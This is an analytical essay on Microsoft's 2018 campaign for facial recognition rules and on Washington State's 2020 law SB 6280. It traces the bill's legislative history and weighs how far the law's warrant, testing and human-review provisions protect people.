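# Microsoft's campaign to regulate facial recognition and Washington State's 2020 law

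## What Microsoft asked governments to do in 2018

Facial recognition software turns a face in an image into a numerical pattern and compares it with stored patterns to confirm or discover a person's identity. Police forces, airports, shops and phone makers all use it. In 2018 Microsoft, which sold such software, began asking governments to regulate it. Brad Smith, the company's president, argued for regulation in a blog post of July 13, *Facial recognition technology*, and made concrete proposals in a second post, *Facial recognition*, on December 6. In March 2020 Washington State passed SB 6280, a law on government use of the technology that Microsoft backed. That June the company said it would not sell facial recognition to US police departments until the country had a national law.

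### How the technology works

The software first finds a face in the picture and lines it up. A neural network, a program trained on very large numbers of photographs, then reduces the face to a list of numbers called a facial template. The system compares two templates to produce a similarity score. If the score reaches a threshold, the system reports that both pictures show the same person. The system's owner sets that threshold, as Grother explains in *Face Recognition* (2026), a talk from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency that tests these products.

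One-to-one matching checks a claimed identity, for instance by comparing a traveller's face with the photo in a passport. A one-to-many search compares an unknown face with every template in a stored set, called a gallery. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*, a gallery can include mug shots, driver's license photos and pictures scraped from the internet.

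Either kind of matching can go wrong in two ways. A false positive links two different people, and a false negative misses a true match. A stricter threshold gives fewer false positives but more false negatives. Large galleries make false positives much more likely, because each stored face adds another chance of a mistake. In the tests for *FRTE Demographics*, NIST sets each product's threshold so that about 3 in 100,000 comparisons of different people produce a match. At that rate, a product that searches a million strangers' faces by making a million separate comparisons would return about 30 false matches. Not all products search this way.

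Police systems often work without a threshold and return a fixed number of candidates, such as the eight with the highest scores, for an officer to look through. If the suspect is not in the gallery, all eight are wrong, and the officer is the only safeguard.

### The evidence on unequal error rates

Smith's worry about bias drew on research from early 2018. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three commercial products, from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. (Gebru worked at Microsoft Research at the time.) Lighter-skinned people made up about 80% of one existing test set and 86% of another, so the researchers built their own from official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist assigned each person's final skin type on a six-point scale, and the researchers then compared four groups.

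Microsoft's product had an overall error rate of 6.3%. The rate was 0.0% for lighter-skinned men, 1.7% for lighter-skinned women, 6.0% for darker-skinned men and 20.8% for darker-skinned women. The other two products did worse on darker-skinned women, with error rates of 34.7% for IBM and 34.5% for Face++. Poorer photographs from some of the African parliaments might have explained part of the gap, so Buolamwini and Gebru looked at South Africa alone, where the photographs were consistent and members' skin types varied widely. All of Microsoft's errors in the South African photographs were on darker-skinned women.

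The products in this test classified faces as male or female rather than matching them, so the figures don't measure how often police software would pick out the wrong person. In July, Smith wrote that facial recognition was more accurate at "identifying" people with lighter complexions, which goes beyond what *Gender Shades* measured, but he described the task correctly in his December post. Direct evidence on matching came a year later, when NIST reported that most of the face recognition algorithms it had studied performed differently across demographic groups. In the newest NIST results, leading products almost never miss a face in a clear and fairly recent photo, but among the top ten the false positive rate for West Africans is on average about 23 times the rate for Eastern Europeans, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

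### The ICE dispute and the July post

A row over immigration prompted the first post. In January 2018 Tom Keane, a Microsoft executive, had blogged about the company's new cloud business with Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the federal immigration police. As Bergen and Bass reported in *Microsoft Removes Mention of ICE Cloud Work After Protests* (2018), Keane advertised facial recognition as one of the tools the agency could use; Microsoft then had $19.14 million in active contracts with ICE. In June, while the Trump administration was separating migrant children from their parents at the Mexican border, a tweet about Keane's post spread quickly. Microsoft deleted the reference to ICE and then put it back. A spokesperson told Gizmodo that the deletion had been a mistake, but would not say whether ICE was using particular tools such as Face API, the company's facial recognition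 service.

Microsoft's account of the contract became firmer over the next few weeks. On June 18 the company said it was "dismayed" by the family separations and "not aware" of its products playing a part in them, as Bach reported in *Microsoft Denounces Trump's Border Separation Policy* (2018). The next day the chief executive, Satya Nadella, told staff that the work for ICE was limited to mail, calendar, messaging and document management. More than 100 employees had signed an open letter demanding an end to the contract, and Bach, in *CEO Satya Nadella Says He's Against Family Separation* (2018), relayed a report that the signers found Nadella's email inadequate. Nadella kept the contract. In July Smith wrote that the company had since confirmed that the contract involved no facial recognition. This doesn't contradict Keane's post, which had described what ICE could do with the service,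 but it rests on Microsoft's word.

Employees at Google, Amazon and Salesforce were making similar demands that summer, as Vanian noted in *Microsoft President* (2018). They wanted their employers to decide which government work was acceptable. Smith's July post was largely a response to them.

Smith thought it more sensible for an elected government to regulate companies than for unelected companies to regulate the government. He held that a government's use of a technology could be managed effectively only if that government regulated it by law. If one or several companies stopped selling facial recognition, he argued, others in the United States or abroad would carry on, and agencies would keep buying. He also argued that an agency doing something objectionable today may do something laudable tomorrow, so the rules should outlast any one administration. For readers surprised that a company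 wanted rules for its own product, he pointed to the car industry, which fought regulation for decades before seat belts and air bags became standard.

Smith listed eight questions for legislators, but Microsoft did not yet propose a law. The questions included whether to restrict the use of an unaided match as evidence of guilt, whether to set minimum accuracy levels, and what rights to give people who believe a system has misidentified them. He wanted Congress to appoint a bipartisan expert commission, modeled on the 9/11 Commission, to answer them. In the meantime, Microsoft would take on facial recognition work more slowly, and it had already turned down some customers.

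The competition argument is a good reason to prefer a law to voluntary restraint, but it does not establish what the law should contain, since a ban would stop Microsoft's rivals as surely as a set of conditions would. It also fits the company's commercial interest, because Microsoft was giving up deals that a less scrupulous seller could take, and a rule for everyone would remove that disadvantage. Smith more or less acknowledged this in a speech on December 6, which the Brookings Institution's *Facial Recognition* (2018) records in full, when he said he wanted a "regulatory floor" so that companies would not have to choose between responsibility and market share. He rejected the suspicion that Microsoft wanted rules because it had fallen behind, and pointed to a recent NIST test of 127 algorithms in which the company's entries ranked at or near the top.

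### The December proposals

By December, Smith had moved from asking for a commission to asking governments to start passing laws in 2019. He warned that in five years the technology might be too widespread to control easily.

Two of the proposals apply to companies that sell facial recognition. The first would require them to document what their products can and cannot do, in terms that customers and consumers understand. The second would require them to let independent groups test the products for accuracy and unfair bias and publish the results. For online services, Smith suggested an application programming interface, which would let a tester's own software send in pictures and receive the results. Some sellers had not taken part in earlier tests, and he hoped that better-informed buyers would push all of them to improve. He told the Brookings Institution audience that the testing rule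 only had to pass "somewhere that matters", because test results available in one state are available everywhere.

The proposals did not include the minimum accuracy level from the July list. When the moderator, Darrell West, asked about one, Smith said he would rather see whether law and market incentives could solve the problem in a couple of years, and add protections if they could not.

Microsoft wanted the law to require organizations to have a qualified person review facial recognition results before making any "consequential" decision, such as one that risks bodily or emotional harm or affects someone's freedom, privacy or human rights. It also wanted the law to make clear that users of the technology remain bound by existing bans on discrimination. Smith called human review far from onerous, but it is less clear how much it protects people. Grother presents evidence that people are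 poor at comparing unfamiliar faces, especially when tired, untrained or short of time. The Federation of American Scientists warns that software tends to fail on the hard cases, where a human reviewer may also be unable to spot the mistake.

Shops and other businesses would mainly have to post a conspicuous notice. The law would then treat anyone who walked in, or kept using a website with such a notice, as having consented. People who objected could ask questions or take their business elsewhere. Smith knew that consumer groups would find this too weak and that European law already demanded more. He argued that the United States could take "one quick step" and learn from experience before deciding whether to go further. This is in some tension with his warning about delay, because if the technology is so hard to control once it has spread, a permissive first rule may be hard to tighten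 later.

The last proposal would let police use facial recognition for ongoing surveillance of a specified person in public places only with a court order, or in an emergency involving imminent danger or a risk of death or serious injury. Judges would normally require probable cause, the standard for a search warrant, with some room for other cases such as missing persons. Smith argued that people's faces deserve as much protection as their phones. He took the idea for the proposal from *Carpenter v. United States*, a June 2018 Supreme Court decision that requires police to get a warrant before obtaining the phone records that show where someone has been.

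Alongside the proposals Microsoft adopted six principles of its own, which it aimed to put into practice by the end of March 2019. They are fairness, transparency, accountability, non-discrimination, notice and consent, and lawful surveillance. Going by the wording that Microsoft published, they differ a good deal in force:

- Transparency and non-discrimination bind the company to do something definite. It will document the limits of its technology, and its terms of service will forbid customers to use the technology for unlawful discrimination.
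- Fairness binds it only to an effort, to "work to" develop and deploy technology that "strives to" treat everyone fairly.
- Accountability and notice and consent are promises of encouragement. Microsoft will encourage customers to keep an appropriate level of human control, and encourage private businesses to give notice and obtain consent.
- Lawful surveillance is mixed. Microsoft will advocate safeguards on police surveillance, and it will not deploy facial recognition where it believes democratic freedoms would be at risk. The second half is a real commitment, though Microsoft is the judge of when it applies.

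Microsoft asked legislators to require human review and notice but only encouraged its own customers to provide them. It could have written both requirements into its contracts, as it did with the ban on unlawful discrimination. Smith's competition argument suggests why it did not, since customers who disliked the terms could buy from someone else.

### The ACLU of Washington's reply

Five days later, the ACLU of Washington, the American Civil Liberties Union's branch in Microsoft's home state, responded with *The best way to prevent a surveillance state* (2018). It accepted Smith's description of the dangers but rejected his remedies as inadequate. It objected mainly that Smith took widespread adoption for granted. It argued that people in a democracy should first get to decide whether they want the technology at all, and that the communities most likely to suffer from it should take part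 in that decision.

The ACLU did not think better testing would solve bias either. Police would use records from a justice system that already falls more heavily on people of color, so even software with equal error rates would add to the surveillance of those communities. Smith had conceded in July that the issues go well beyond bias, but the testing proposal does not address this added surveillance.

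The ACLU asked what happens to consent when the only grocery store in a neighborhood uses facial recognition. People with little money, a disability or limited mobility cannot shop elsewhere, and if every store uses it, nobody can. I think this is the ACLU's most damaging objection, because Smith's proposal treats entering a store as consent, which makes sense only if the customer could have stayed out.

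The rule on police tracking drew two criticisms. The ACLU expected officers to abuse the emergency exception, as it said they had abused similar provisions after the attacks of September 11, 2001, though it named no particular statute or case. The second criticism, which the rule's wording supports, was that police would need a court order only to track a specified individual, although Smith had warned of a government able to follow "everyone everywhere". A city could run facial recognition on every passer-by without an order if it had no particular suspect in mind. The rule also would not cover the ordinary police search, in which an officer compares one photo of an unknown suspect with a gallery of mug shots.

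Dozens of police agencies in Washington State already had access to some form of the technology, according to public records that the ACLU of Washington had requested. The group called on Microsoft to stop selling facial recognition to governments and to support a federal moratorium, which would ban government use while the country debated the matter. Smith, by contrast, had told the Brookings audience that Microsoft was already working with legislators on the wording of bills, and that a state or city would probably act before Congress did, perhaps in the first half of 2019.

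## How the Washington bill became law, and Microsoft's part in it

Smith had expected that a state or city might act in the first half of 2019, and Washington, Microsoft's home state, nearly did. Its legislators considered two bills that year. One would have temporarily stopped government agencies from using facial recognition. The other would have let them keep using it under conditions close to those Smith had proposed. Both failed, but parts of each reappeared in the 2020 law.

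### The two bills of 2019

The stricter bill, HB 1654, had sponsors from both parties. Its first published version barred state and local agencies from obtaining or using facial recognition until several conditions were met. One was that the attorney general certify the results of independent accuracy tests on the five most commonly available systems.

Microsoft opposed the bill in substance but did not register as an opponent. It sent Natasha Crampton to the committee hearing in February, and the Washington State Legislature's *House Bill Report HB 1654* (2019) lists her under "Other" rather than "Opposed". The staff summary does not attach names to remarks, but the only other witness in that group came from the Department of Licensing. Crampton was therefore presumably the witness who complained that the bill blocked "many positive uses", such as reuniting missing children with their families.

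The House technology committee soon softened the bill. Agencies could use facial recognition if they followed the state's existing rules on biometric data, which require notice and consent. This arrangement would last until the attorney general had reported on bias, a task force had reported on the consequences and the legislature had passed restrictions. Six days later the House Appropriations Committee struck out almost everything. According to the Washington State Legislature's later report, the only rule left was that police could not use a facial recognition result as the sole basis for probable cause. Representative Cindy Ryu, the bill's prime sponsor, sat on that committee and declined to recommend what remained.

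Microsoft backed SB 5376, the Washington Privacy Act. Senator Reuven Carlyle introduced it after meeting Smith, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI State-Law Champ's Influence Grows With Political Adaptation*, and Microsoft helped draft it, according to Wired's *Microsoft Looms Over the Privacy Debate in Its Home State* (2020). Most of the bill concerned consumer data, but it also regulated how companies and government used facial recognition. Its limits on tracking people in public nearly matched those in Smith's December 2018 post, based on the account in Biometric Update's *Facial biometrics specifically addressed in proposed Washington State data protection bill*.

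The Senate passed SB 5376 by 46 votes to 1. House legislators added a requirement that companies certify, before deployment, that their facial recognition worked equally well for all skin tones and genders. Microsoft, which had helped write the bill, then opposed the House version. Smith had told his Brookings audience that he would rather not legislate a similar minimum standard yet.

House Democratic leaders removed the bill's contents to keep it alive past a deadline and opened private talks on a replacement. According to *Seeking compromise on data privacy, Dems found controversy* (Cornfield, 2019), the participants were seven legislators, Microsoft, Amazon, Comcast and the state's main business association. The consumer, civil rights and police groups that had opposed the bill were not invited. The participants met five times in three days, while one of them, Representative Zack Hudgins,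 shared the drafts with dozens of people outside the talks. Shankar Narayan of the ACLU of Washington accused the companies of trying to "regulate their own business as loosely as possible". The House never voted on a new text, and the bill died in April.

### Nguyen's bill and Entenman's moratorium

Carlyle and his allies tried again in January 2020, this time with two bills. SB 6281 revived the privacy act, including its facial recognition rules for companies. SB 6280 dealt with government use of facial recognition. Its prime sponsor was Joe Nguyen, a first-term Democratic senator who worked as a program manager at Microsoft. Carlyle and eight other senators co-sponsored it.

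At the Senate hearing, Ryan Harkins, a policy director at Microsoft, praised the sponsors' work while Nguyen sat facing him among the senators. Wired reported objections from other sellers. Motorola, which sells surveillance systems, called the warrant requirement too onerous, and Axon, which makes police body cameras, worried that outside testing could expose trade secrets. Microsoft had been asking for both rules since 2018. The objections fit Smith's idea of a regulatory floor that would bind Microsoft's rivals too.

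Jennifer Lee of the ACLU told Nguyen that his bill ignored marginalized communities. He answered that he had met plenty of their representatives. Lee replied that respecting those communities would mean pausing facial recognition until the public could decide whether it wanted the technology.

Representative Debra Entenman proposed such a pause in the House. Her bill, HB 2856, would have barred state and local agencies from using facial recognition until July 1, 2023. It would also have applied to shops, restaurants and other places open to the public, which Nguyen's bill did not cover. The legislature's *House Bill Report HB 2856* (2020) shows that all nine members of the House technology committee supported it, over objections from Axon, Motorola, the sheriffs' and police chiefs' association and the state business association. Microsoft did not testify. The bill went to the Rules Committee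 on February 6 and got no further, according to LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2020).

The Senate passed SB 6280 on February 19 by 30 votes to 18. The bill then went to the House committee that had just endorsed a moratorium.

### The House hearing and amendments

Only two people, Nguyen and Microsoft's lobbyist Irene Plenefisch, spoke for SB 6280 at the committee's hearing in late February, according to the legislature's *House Bill Report ESSB 6280* (2020). They argued that the bill would allow beneficial uses while guarding against harm, and that thoughtful regulation often improves markets for both buyers and sellers.

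Seven people spoke against it, including representatives of the ACLU of Washington, the Council on American-Islamic Relations, two associations of defense lawyers, the sheriffs' and police chiefs' association and the Security Industry Association. The staff summary again leaves out who said what. Some opponents wanted a moratorium until a task force had reported. They complained that the bill relied on transparency without consequences for agencies that broke the rules, and that it restricted only one narrow kind of surveillance. One compared facial recognition to plutonium, which has a few good uses but is otherwise extremely dangerous.

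Police objected that the bill would hamper law enforcement. At the earlier Senate hearing, the chiefs' association had argued that a warrant was unnecessary because nobody has an expectation of privacy in public. Industry opponents wanted an exemption for people who choose to have their identity checked, for example to enter a secure building. They also said small developers should be able to meet the testing requirement through NIST's program.

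The committee rewrote the bill, and the full House passed it on March 6 by 63 votes to 33. Four of the House's additions did not survive into the final law:

- A city council, county council or other governing body would have had to approve an agency's plan to use facial recognition. It would later have had to adopt the accountability report, the public document an agency must produce before acquiring or using the technology, in an open meeting.
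- Agencies already using facial recognition would have had to suspend it until they complied with the law.
- People injured by an agency's violation could have sued. They could have obtained court orders and their legal fees, but no damages.
- Private companies would have had to post notices, obtain consent before adding a customer's face to a gallery, open their software to outside testing and provide human review of important decisions. Injured people could have sued them for actual damages or $7,500 per violation, whichever was greater.

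Microsoft's formal position seems to have changed as the bill was amended. After the technology committee amended the bill, Plenefisch testified again, this time before the Appropriations Committee. The report lists nobody there as supporting or opposing the bill and places all the testimony under "Other". It does not show which amendments troubled the company, if any did.

### The conference and the veto

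The Senate refused to accept the House's changes. Technology companies disliked them, and so did the Association of Washington Cities, which in *House passes amended facial recognition bill with private right of action added* (2020) urged cities to ask their legislators to remove the right to sue. The House insisted on its version, so negotiators from both chambers met in a conference committee.

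They brought a first compromise to the Senate on March 12, the last day of the session. Council approval, the suspension of existing use and the right to sue had already been removed from this text, the legislature's *ESSB 6280* (2020). It kept rules for private companies, though it let a store add a suspected shoplifter's face to its gallery without consent if the store had probable cause. It required government agencies to get a warrant for any identification, except in emergencies and in some cases involving missing or dead people. A detective would normally have needed a judge's permission to compare a suspect's photo with a gallery of mug shots.

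The Senate voted this version down. The same day, the negotiators returned with a text that dropped the company rules and required a warrant only for ongoing surveillance, persistent tracking, and real-time or near-real-time identification. They also moved the effective date from 90 days after the session, as in the House version, to July 1, 2021. For everyday policing, the narrower warrant rule was probably the largest concession in the negotiations, because it did not cover ordinary photo searches. Support had fallen in both chambers by the last votes, which the legislature's *Final Bill Report ESSB 6280* (2020) gives as 53 to 43 in the House and 27 to 21 in the Senate.

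The companion privacy bill failed in the same session, mainly because the chambers could not agree on a right to sue, as Orrick's *Tale of Two Acts* (2020) explained. Microsoft therefore did not get the rules for private companies that it had asked for in 2018.

In Washington State House Democrats' *House and Senate reach agreement on facial recognition rules*, Entenman called the outcome "a sensible compromise" with adequate guardrails. Hudgins, who chaired the technology committee, thought the bill was imperfect and looked forward to working on improvements with the task force it created. Eight of the task force's 21 seats were for groups representing communities with a history of being surveilled.

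Governor Jay Inslee signed the bill on March 31 but vetoed the task force. In his veto message, printed with the legislature's *Engrossed Substitute Senate Bill 6280* (2020), he called the task force's purpose very important but noted that it was "not funded in the budget". He suggested that a university policy center assess the situation first. The bill had included a task force since Nguyen introduced it, and legislators had raised the number of seats for those communities' groups from two to eight. The ACLU of Washington objected in *ACLU-WA Statement on Insufficient Facial Recognition Regulations (SB 6280) Becoming Law* that Inslee had removed the communities' seat at the table.

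### Did a Microsoft employee write the law?

Three days after the signing, OneZero published Dave Gershgorn's *A Microsoft Employee Literally Wrote Washington's Facial Recognition Law*. Gershgorn reports that Nguyen sponsored the bill and that Microsoft championed it, but he offers no evidence about who drafted it, so the article doesn't support its headline. Quartz later repeated as fact that a Microsoft employee had written the law.

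Wired reported Nguyen's job in January, early enough to inform legislators' votes. Smith also mentioned it in Microsoft's *Finally, progress on regulating facial recognition*, where he thanked Nguyen and Entenman, but he did so on the day of the signing, after legislators had voted.

Washington's state legislators are part-time, and Nguyen said in his defense to Wired in January that he had three children and a mortgage and could not give up his job at Microsoft. He also said that he was concerned about misuse of the technology, that he was putting "more regulation and oversight" on the industry, and that the bill would need many votes besides his own. In 2024 he denied to Bloomberg Law that Microsoft had had undue influence over him and said he had never discussed legislative business with his employers. That is hard to reconcile with his 2020 statement that he had met representatives of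 large technology companies, including Microsoft, unless he was distinguishing the company's lobbyists from his own managers.

Washington's ethics rules are fairly permissive about such jobs. State law forbids legislators to hold interests that conflict with their official duties, but the Legislative Ethics Board starts from a presumption in favor of outside employment. In another legislator's case, the board treated sponsoring bills as a protected core activity. But the board's *Ethics Board Manual* (2013) bars jobs that depend on legislative results or on support for the employer's agenda. The Legislative Ethics Board (2023) found a violation when Representative Chris Corry became a policy center's director of government reform, a job that included presenting the center's research to the public and the media. Managing programs at Microsoft is a different kind of work, and nothing in the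 public accounts suggests that Nguyen's job depended on the bill.

Legislators could recuse themselves but rarely did. KNKX's *In citizen legislature conflict of interest lines blurred* (2013) described a representative who worked for a labor union while chairing a labor committee and saw no conflict, and a House leader, Richard DeBolt, who had to step aside in 2011 from a bill that directly affected his employer. SB 6280 regulated government agencies, but it also required their suppliers to open products to testing, and Microsoft sold such products. Nguyen therefore appeared to have a conflict of interest, even if he broke no rule.

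There is better evidence that Microsoft influenced the text than that Nguyen wrote it. The company had helped draft the 2019 bill on which the 2020 bills were based. Wired judged that the facial recognition provisions of the two new bills mostly matched Microsoft's 2018 suggestions. The legislature's *Senate Bill 6280* (2020), Nguyen's version as introduced, matches them on testing, human review and police tracking, and its definition of an emergency uses almost the same words as Smith's proposal. Microsoft also lobbied in person. Harkins and Plenefisch testified, and in February Smith discussed the pending bills on the state's public affairs channel, in TVW's *The Impact* (2020).

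But much of the bill had no counterpart in Smith's proposals, including the accountability report and the duty to tell criminal defendants that facial recognition had been used on them. The legislature also changed Nguyen's bill. His version let a supplier decide whether a test that found bias was valid before the supplier had to respond; the final law gives the supplier 90 days to produce and carry out a plan. Legislators added a ban on searches based on sketches and revived the rule on probable cause from the 2019 moratorium bill. Legislators also loosened some requirements. Nguyen's bill required annual public reports on each agency's use of the technology, but the final law does not. It also excuses services already under contract from the accountability report until the contract comes up for renewal.

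The headline therefore overstates Microsoft's role. A Microsoft employee sponsored the bill, and the company shaped much of the original version, but a divided legislature rewrote it over two months. Microsoft may have had more influence on what legislators thought they could pass. Nguyen told Bloomberg Law that he had not opposed a right to sue in the privacy bill, but had seen no point in backing one that the technology companies would resist.

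### Similar bills in other states

Microsoft promoted the same approach outside Washington. Technology companies, led by Microsoft, sent lobbyists to state capitals across the country to support what Quartz called loose regulations on facial recognition instead of bans. Legislators in four other states took up similar bills after Nguyen introduced his in January 2020.

Quartz found nearly identical language on human review in bills in California, Maryland, Idaho and South Dakota, and Microsoft was lobbying in all four states. Jameson Spivack, a policy researcher at Georgetown University, told Quartz that the resemblance was evidence of companies' influence, and that they could steer the debate by acting before calls for bans gathered strength.

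The companion privacy act never passed in Washington, but it too became a model. Industry lobbyists took it to other states, and Virginia adopted a version in 2021. Keir Lamont of the Future of Privacy Forum told Bloomberg Law that by 2024 at least 17 state privacy laws could be traced to it. Those laws leave enforcement to state attorneys general, an arrangement Washington's House had refused to accept.

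## What the law requires and where critics find it weak

SB 6280 binds only state and local agencies in Washington. It covers any technology they use to identify people by their faces, verify a claimed identity or track someone in photos or video. It doesn't cover unlocking a phone with a face, or software that blurs faces before police release a recording, as long as the software keeps no biometric data. The rules are in the Washington State Legislature's *Chapter 43.386 RCW Facial Recognition*, and many of them apply before an agency runs its first search.

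### Notices and accountability reports

The agency first files a notice of intent that states what it wants the technology for. A city or county department files with its council, a port with its commission and a state agency with the Technology Services Board.

The agency must next produce an accountability report that names the product, vendor and version and describes what the software can do, including foreseeable abilities the agency does not plan to use. The report must explain which decisions the software will inform, who may use it and when, how long the agency will keep the data and who else will have access. It must also give the rate of false matches, the agency's plan for any independently measured error rate above 1%, and the likely effects on civil liberties and marginalized communities. Vendors must disclose any complaints or reports of bias.

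Before finalizing the report, the agency must invite public comment, hold at least three community meetings and "consider" what people say. It must make the final version public at least 90 days before it starts using the technology, and update the report every two years. It must consult the public again before using the technology for a new purpose.

On the day of the signing, Microsoft called this a "thorough accountability model". The ACLU of Washington replied that the reports provide no actual accountability, partly because nobody has to approve them. The ACLU is right about approval, since the law requires a council to post the report on its website but not to vote on it. A council can still stop a project, for example by passing an ordinance, but it has to take the initiative.

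The ACLU also wrote that agencies could use the technology while they were still writing the report. This is wrong for new systems, because an agency must finish the report and wait out the 90 days before using one. It is true of systems that were under contract on July 1, 2021, which need no notice or report until the agency renews or extends the contract. An agency with a long contract could go years without publishing anything.

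The Security Industry Association's *Washington Facial Recognition Law FAQ* (2020) overstates this exemption by listing older contracts among the uses that need not comply with the law's mandates. The statute excuses them only from the notice and the report, so the rules on warrants, training and human review still apply.

Some uses fall outside the whole chapter:

- **Driver's licenses.** The Department of Licensing uses facial recognition to check whether an applicant already has a license or ID card under another identity. Police cannot search its system directly. According to Atlas of Surveillance's *Washington Department of Licensing*, an entry in a database of police technology, the department will run a photo for them if they have a court order.
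- **Federal programs.** The chapter does not apply where a federal regulation or order requires an agency to use a particular system, or where the agency works with a federal partner to carry out a mandate from Congress.
- **Travel.** Agencies may help a federal agency verify travelers' identities at airports and seaports.

Agencies that rely on the federal or travel exemption must still report the use to their council, commission or board.

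### Testing, training and human review

An agency must require its supplier to offer an application programming interface or something similar, so that outsiders can test the software's accuracy across race, skin tone, gender, age, disability and other characteristics. If independent tests find "material unfair performance differences", the supplier has 90 days to produce and carry out a plan to reduce them. The testers must share enough of their method and data for the supplier to reproduce the result.

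This provision turned Smith's 2018 testing proposal into law, and Microsoft defended it with the same argument about better-informed buyers. But the law does not require anyone to run a test. It also does not specify how large a difference must be to count as material, or who decides. An agency may keep using the product while the supplier works on its plan.

Everyone who operates the software, or handles personal data from it, needs periodic training in its limits and in how to act on its results. An agency that uses facial recognition for decisions about things such as criminal justice, housing, jobs, health care or access to food and water must also test the software under the conditions of its intended use and subject those decisions to meaningful human review.

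The ACLU objected that agencies could use facial recognition to deny people basic necessities, as long as a person reviewed the decision. The law gives agencies no new power to deny anyone food or housing, but it does not forbid them from relying on a facial recognition match when they do.

Microsoft and the ACLU both misdescribed the human review that the law requires. Microsoft wrote that a human "must verify the individual's identity" before a denial of service. The statute requires only "review or oversight" by a trained person who can change the decision, and a supervisor who never looks at the faces might satisfy that. The ACLU left out the training requirement when it quoted the law's definition. Its more serious point was that people tend to defer to a computer's output. Training may help with that, but probably not enough, given Grother's evidence that people are poor at comparing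 unfamiliar faces.

### When police need a warrant

An agency needs a warrant for three uses of facial recognition:

- **Ongoing surveillance** means following a specified person's movements through public places over time, either live or in recordings. A single recognition does not count if nobody goes on to track the person.
- **Real-time or near real-time identification** means matching an unknown person, more or less as events happen, against a gallery of people whose identities the agency knows. The law does not say how old footage must be before it stops being "near real-time".
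- **Persistent tracking** means following someone without identifying them. It becomes persistent when the agency keeps the facial template for more than 48 hours, or links the tracking data to other data that make the person identifiable.

An agency can act without a warrant in an emergency, which the law calls "exigent circumstances", or with a court order to find or identify a missing person or to identify a dead one. For this order, an officer only has to certify, and the court only has to find, that the information is likely to be relevant.

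Suppose a shop's camera records a theft, and the next day a detective compares a still from the video with the county's booking photographs. She does not need a warrant, because she is trying once to recognize someone in a recording and is not tracking anybody. But she may not search with a sketch, or substantively alter the still in a way the software's maker did not intend.

Now suppose she connects the software to street cameras and has it check every passer-by against the same booking photographs. This is real-time identification, so she needs a warrant unless there is an emergency. She would also need one to trace the suspect's movements through a month of street recordings, because that is ongoing surveillance.

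Microsoft called these limits "protection against mass surveillance". The ACLU objected that most uses need no warrant and claimed that agencies could surveil whole crowds at stadiums, places of worship or street corners "without any restrictions".

The statute does not support that claim. Matching faces in a live crowd against a gallery of known people is real-time identification. The law also forbids agencies to use facial recognition on people because of their religion, political views or participation in a lawful event, or to use it to create a record of how people exercise their First Amendment rights. Those bans cover both recorded footage and live video, and they apply even when police have a warrant, so scanning a congregation because of its faith would be illegal.

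The ACLU would have had a stronger case if it had said that the restrictions leave gaps. Police can record a crowd and search the footage later. They can say that they were looking for a robber who happened to be at the rally. The definition of identification also seems to leave a gap, because it covers only people whose identities the agency already knows. Read literally, the law would let police scan a live crowd for a suspect they knew only from a photograph, as long as they did not track him after the software found him. The statute calls this "recognition", and the ACLU lists recognition among the uses that need no warrant. A court might well reject such a literal reading.

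Police and the security industry thought the law went too far. Police had told legislators that it would hamper their work. The Security Industry Association noted that the limit on real-time identification appears to rule out even a single recognition without a warrant, a court order or an emergency, so an agency could not routinely use a camera at a station entrance to find people wanted for arrest. The association also warned that some ordinary cameras can create a template of a face and follow it without identifying anyone, so an agency might trigger the tracking rule by accident. It expected regulations and probably court rulings to settle these questions, but the law does not direct any agency to write regulations.

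The objection has some force for live watch lists but little for ordinary investigations, where the detective in the example can search without asking a judge. Cities complained instead about paperwork. The Association of Washington Cities asked for a single annual report in place of several in *Bill establishing facial recognition regulations receives a hearing* (2020).

Each January, judges must report to the state's court administrator on the surveillance warrants that expired in the previous year and the applications they denied. Their reports include who applied, how long the surveillance lasted and in what kinds of public space it took place. Agencies must give their council, commission or board a demographic summary of the people named in their applications. Microsoft described the reports on warrants as "public", but the law does not require anyone to publish them. The reports also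 omit surveillance under the emergency exception, which does not need a judge's approval.

### Wrongful arrests and the probable-cause rule

Police in Washington may not use a facial recognition result as the sole basis for probable cause, but they may combine it with other evidence. Agencies that use the technology on a criminal defendant must also tell the defendant "in a timely manner prior to trial."

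In April 2026, Yu and Wessler of the ACLU counted 14 people in the United States whom police were publicly known to have wrongfully arrested after a false match (*More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance*). None of the cases involved Washington police, but this is weak evidence that the first rule works. All 14 cases came from departments in ten states, so most states had no known cases, and a case is counted only if someone finds out that police used the software.

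In at least seven of these arrests, police put the person the software had picked into a photo lineup. Because facial recognition finds people who look like the suspect, the innocent person resembled the culprit more than the others in the lineup did, and the witness picked that person. In Washington, the witness's choice would presumably count as other evidence, so the rule would not have stopped the arrest. Wessler (2024) had already argued in *Police Say a Simple Warning Will Prevent Face Recognition Wrongful Arrests* that such follow-up steps can compound the software's errors.

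Detroit now has a stricter rule. Under the settlement of a lawsuit by Robert Williams, whom Detroit police wrongfully arrested in 2020, officers can no longer request an arrest warrant based only on a facial recognition lead and a photo lineup. According to the ACLU of Michigan, they also may not hold a lineup based solely on such a lead. Indiana has put a similar protection into state law.

The newest case on the list would have tested Washington's law in other ways. Kimberlee Williams, a grandmother in Oklahoma, spent six months in jail over bank frauds in Maryland, a state she had never visited. A bank investigator had emailed a picture of the suspect to a group of police and private investigators. Someone in the group ran it through facial recognition and sent back Williams's name. Detectives compared the photos themselves, thought the two women looked alike and did not check whether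 Williams could have been in Maryland. They did not tell the court about the software when they applied for the arrest warrant.

Washington's statute does not specify whether an officer's impression of two photos counts as other evidence. Its disclosure rule allows police to leave the search out of a warrant application, since it requires only that the defendant learn of the search before trial. If a private investigator ran the search, neither rule would clearly apply, because the chapter defines a facial recognition service as technology that a state or local agency uses.

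### Enforcement and the local bans

The chapter contains no penalty for an agency that breaks it and no private right of action. The ACLU's claim that "nothing will happen" to agencies that ignore the law is slightly too strong because, as Microsoft pointed out, disclosure would let defendants challenge an unlawful or flawed use in court. But the chapter does not require courts to exclude the evidence, and a person whom police searched for but never charged has no right to be told about the search. I think weak enforcement is the law's most serious problem, since all its other safeguards depend on agencies choosing to comply.

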